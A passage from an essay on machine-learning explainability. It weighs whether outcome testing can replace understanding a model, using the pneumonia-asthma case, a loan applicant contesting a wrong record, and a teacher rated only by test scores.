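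The 2023 claim is about what people need in order to understand a decision, so these results neither support nor refute it. They do weaken one practical reason for wanting models with few features, since people may understand such a model and still use it badly. An experiment could test understanding and use separately by asking people to predict how the model would respond to a changed case and then make their own decision. If they predicted the model's response correctly but followed its wrong advice, the explanation would have given them some understanding without improving their decisions.

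### Whether testing can replace understanding

Some philosophers doubt that people need to understand models as often as others suppose. *Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) challenges the common view that machine learning has an important "black box problem". *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London) examines the claim that a medical system should be able to justify its recommendations as well as make accurate ones.

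Sceptics argue that measuring a model's results can serve the purposes for which people want to understand its decisions. A hospital that wants to miss fewer cancers can count how many it misses with and without the model. If it worries that the model works less well for women, it can compare error rates for women and men. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had evidence that it did. The experiments on advice add some support. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, a confidence score helped people as much as the explanations did, and a confidence score is evidence about reliability.

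However, tests can mislead when a model will be used in new conditions. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that they work beyond their original data or to combine them well with clinicians' judgement. For example, the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma fitted past records and would have become dangerous only once a hospital used the model to set priorities. People found the mistake by reading the model, whereas a trial could have revealed it only by exposing patients to the danger.

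The need to understand a model's decisions may also depend on how much authority the model has. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the medical debate, finds compelling arguments against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### Contesting a decision

Testing is least useful to someone who wants to challenge a particular decision. Suppose tests show that the bank's model is right about 95% of applicants. Ruth still can't tell from this whether she is among the other 5%. If the two missed payments on her record belong to another customer with the same name, she can't object unless she knows they counted against her. The bank could reduce such errors by checking its records more often, but Ruth would still have no way to challenge an error it missed.

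A person may also object to what a model measures. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a teacher whose rating changed dramatically from one year to the next under a system that relied only on students' test scores. A teacher who knew what the system measured could argue that good teaching involves more than raising scores. Further testing of the system would not answer that objection if the testers also used students' scores to decide who was a good teacher.

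The number of features a person needs to see depends on the complaint. Ruth needs to see only the wrong entry, although a letter that gives one main reason might omit it. The teacher's complaint is about what the system leaves out, so the teacher needs to know everything it uses. The real system used only one measure. If it had used forty, an explanation that named the top three could not have shown whether classroom observation was among the other 37.
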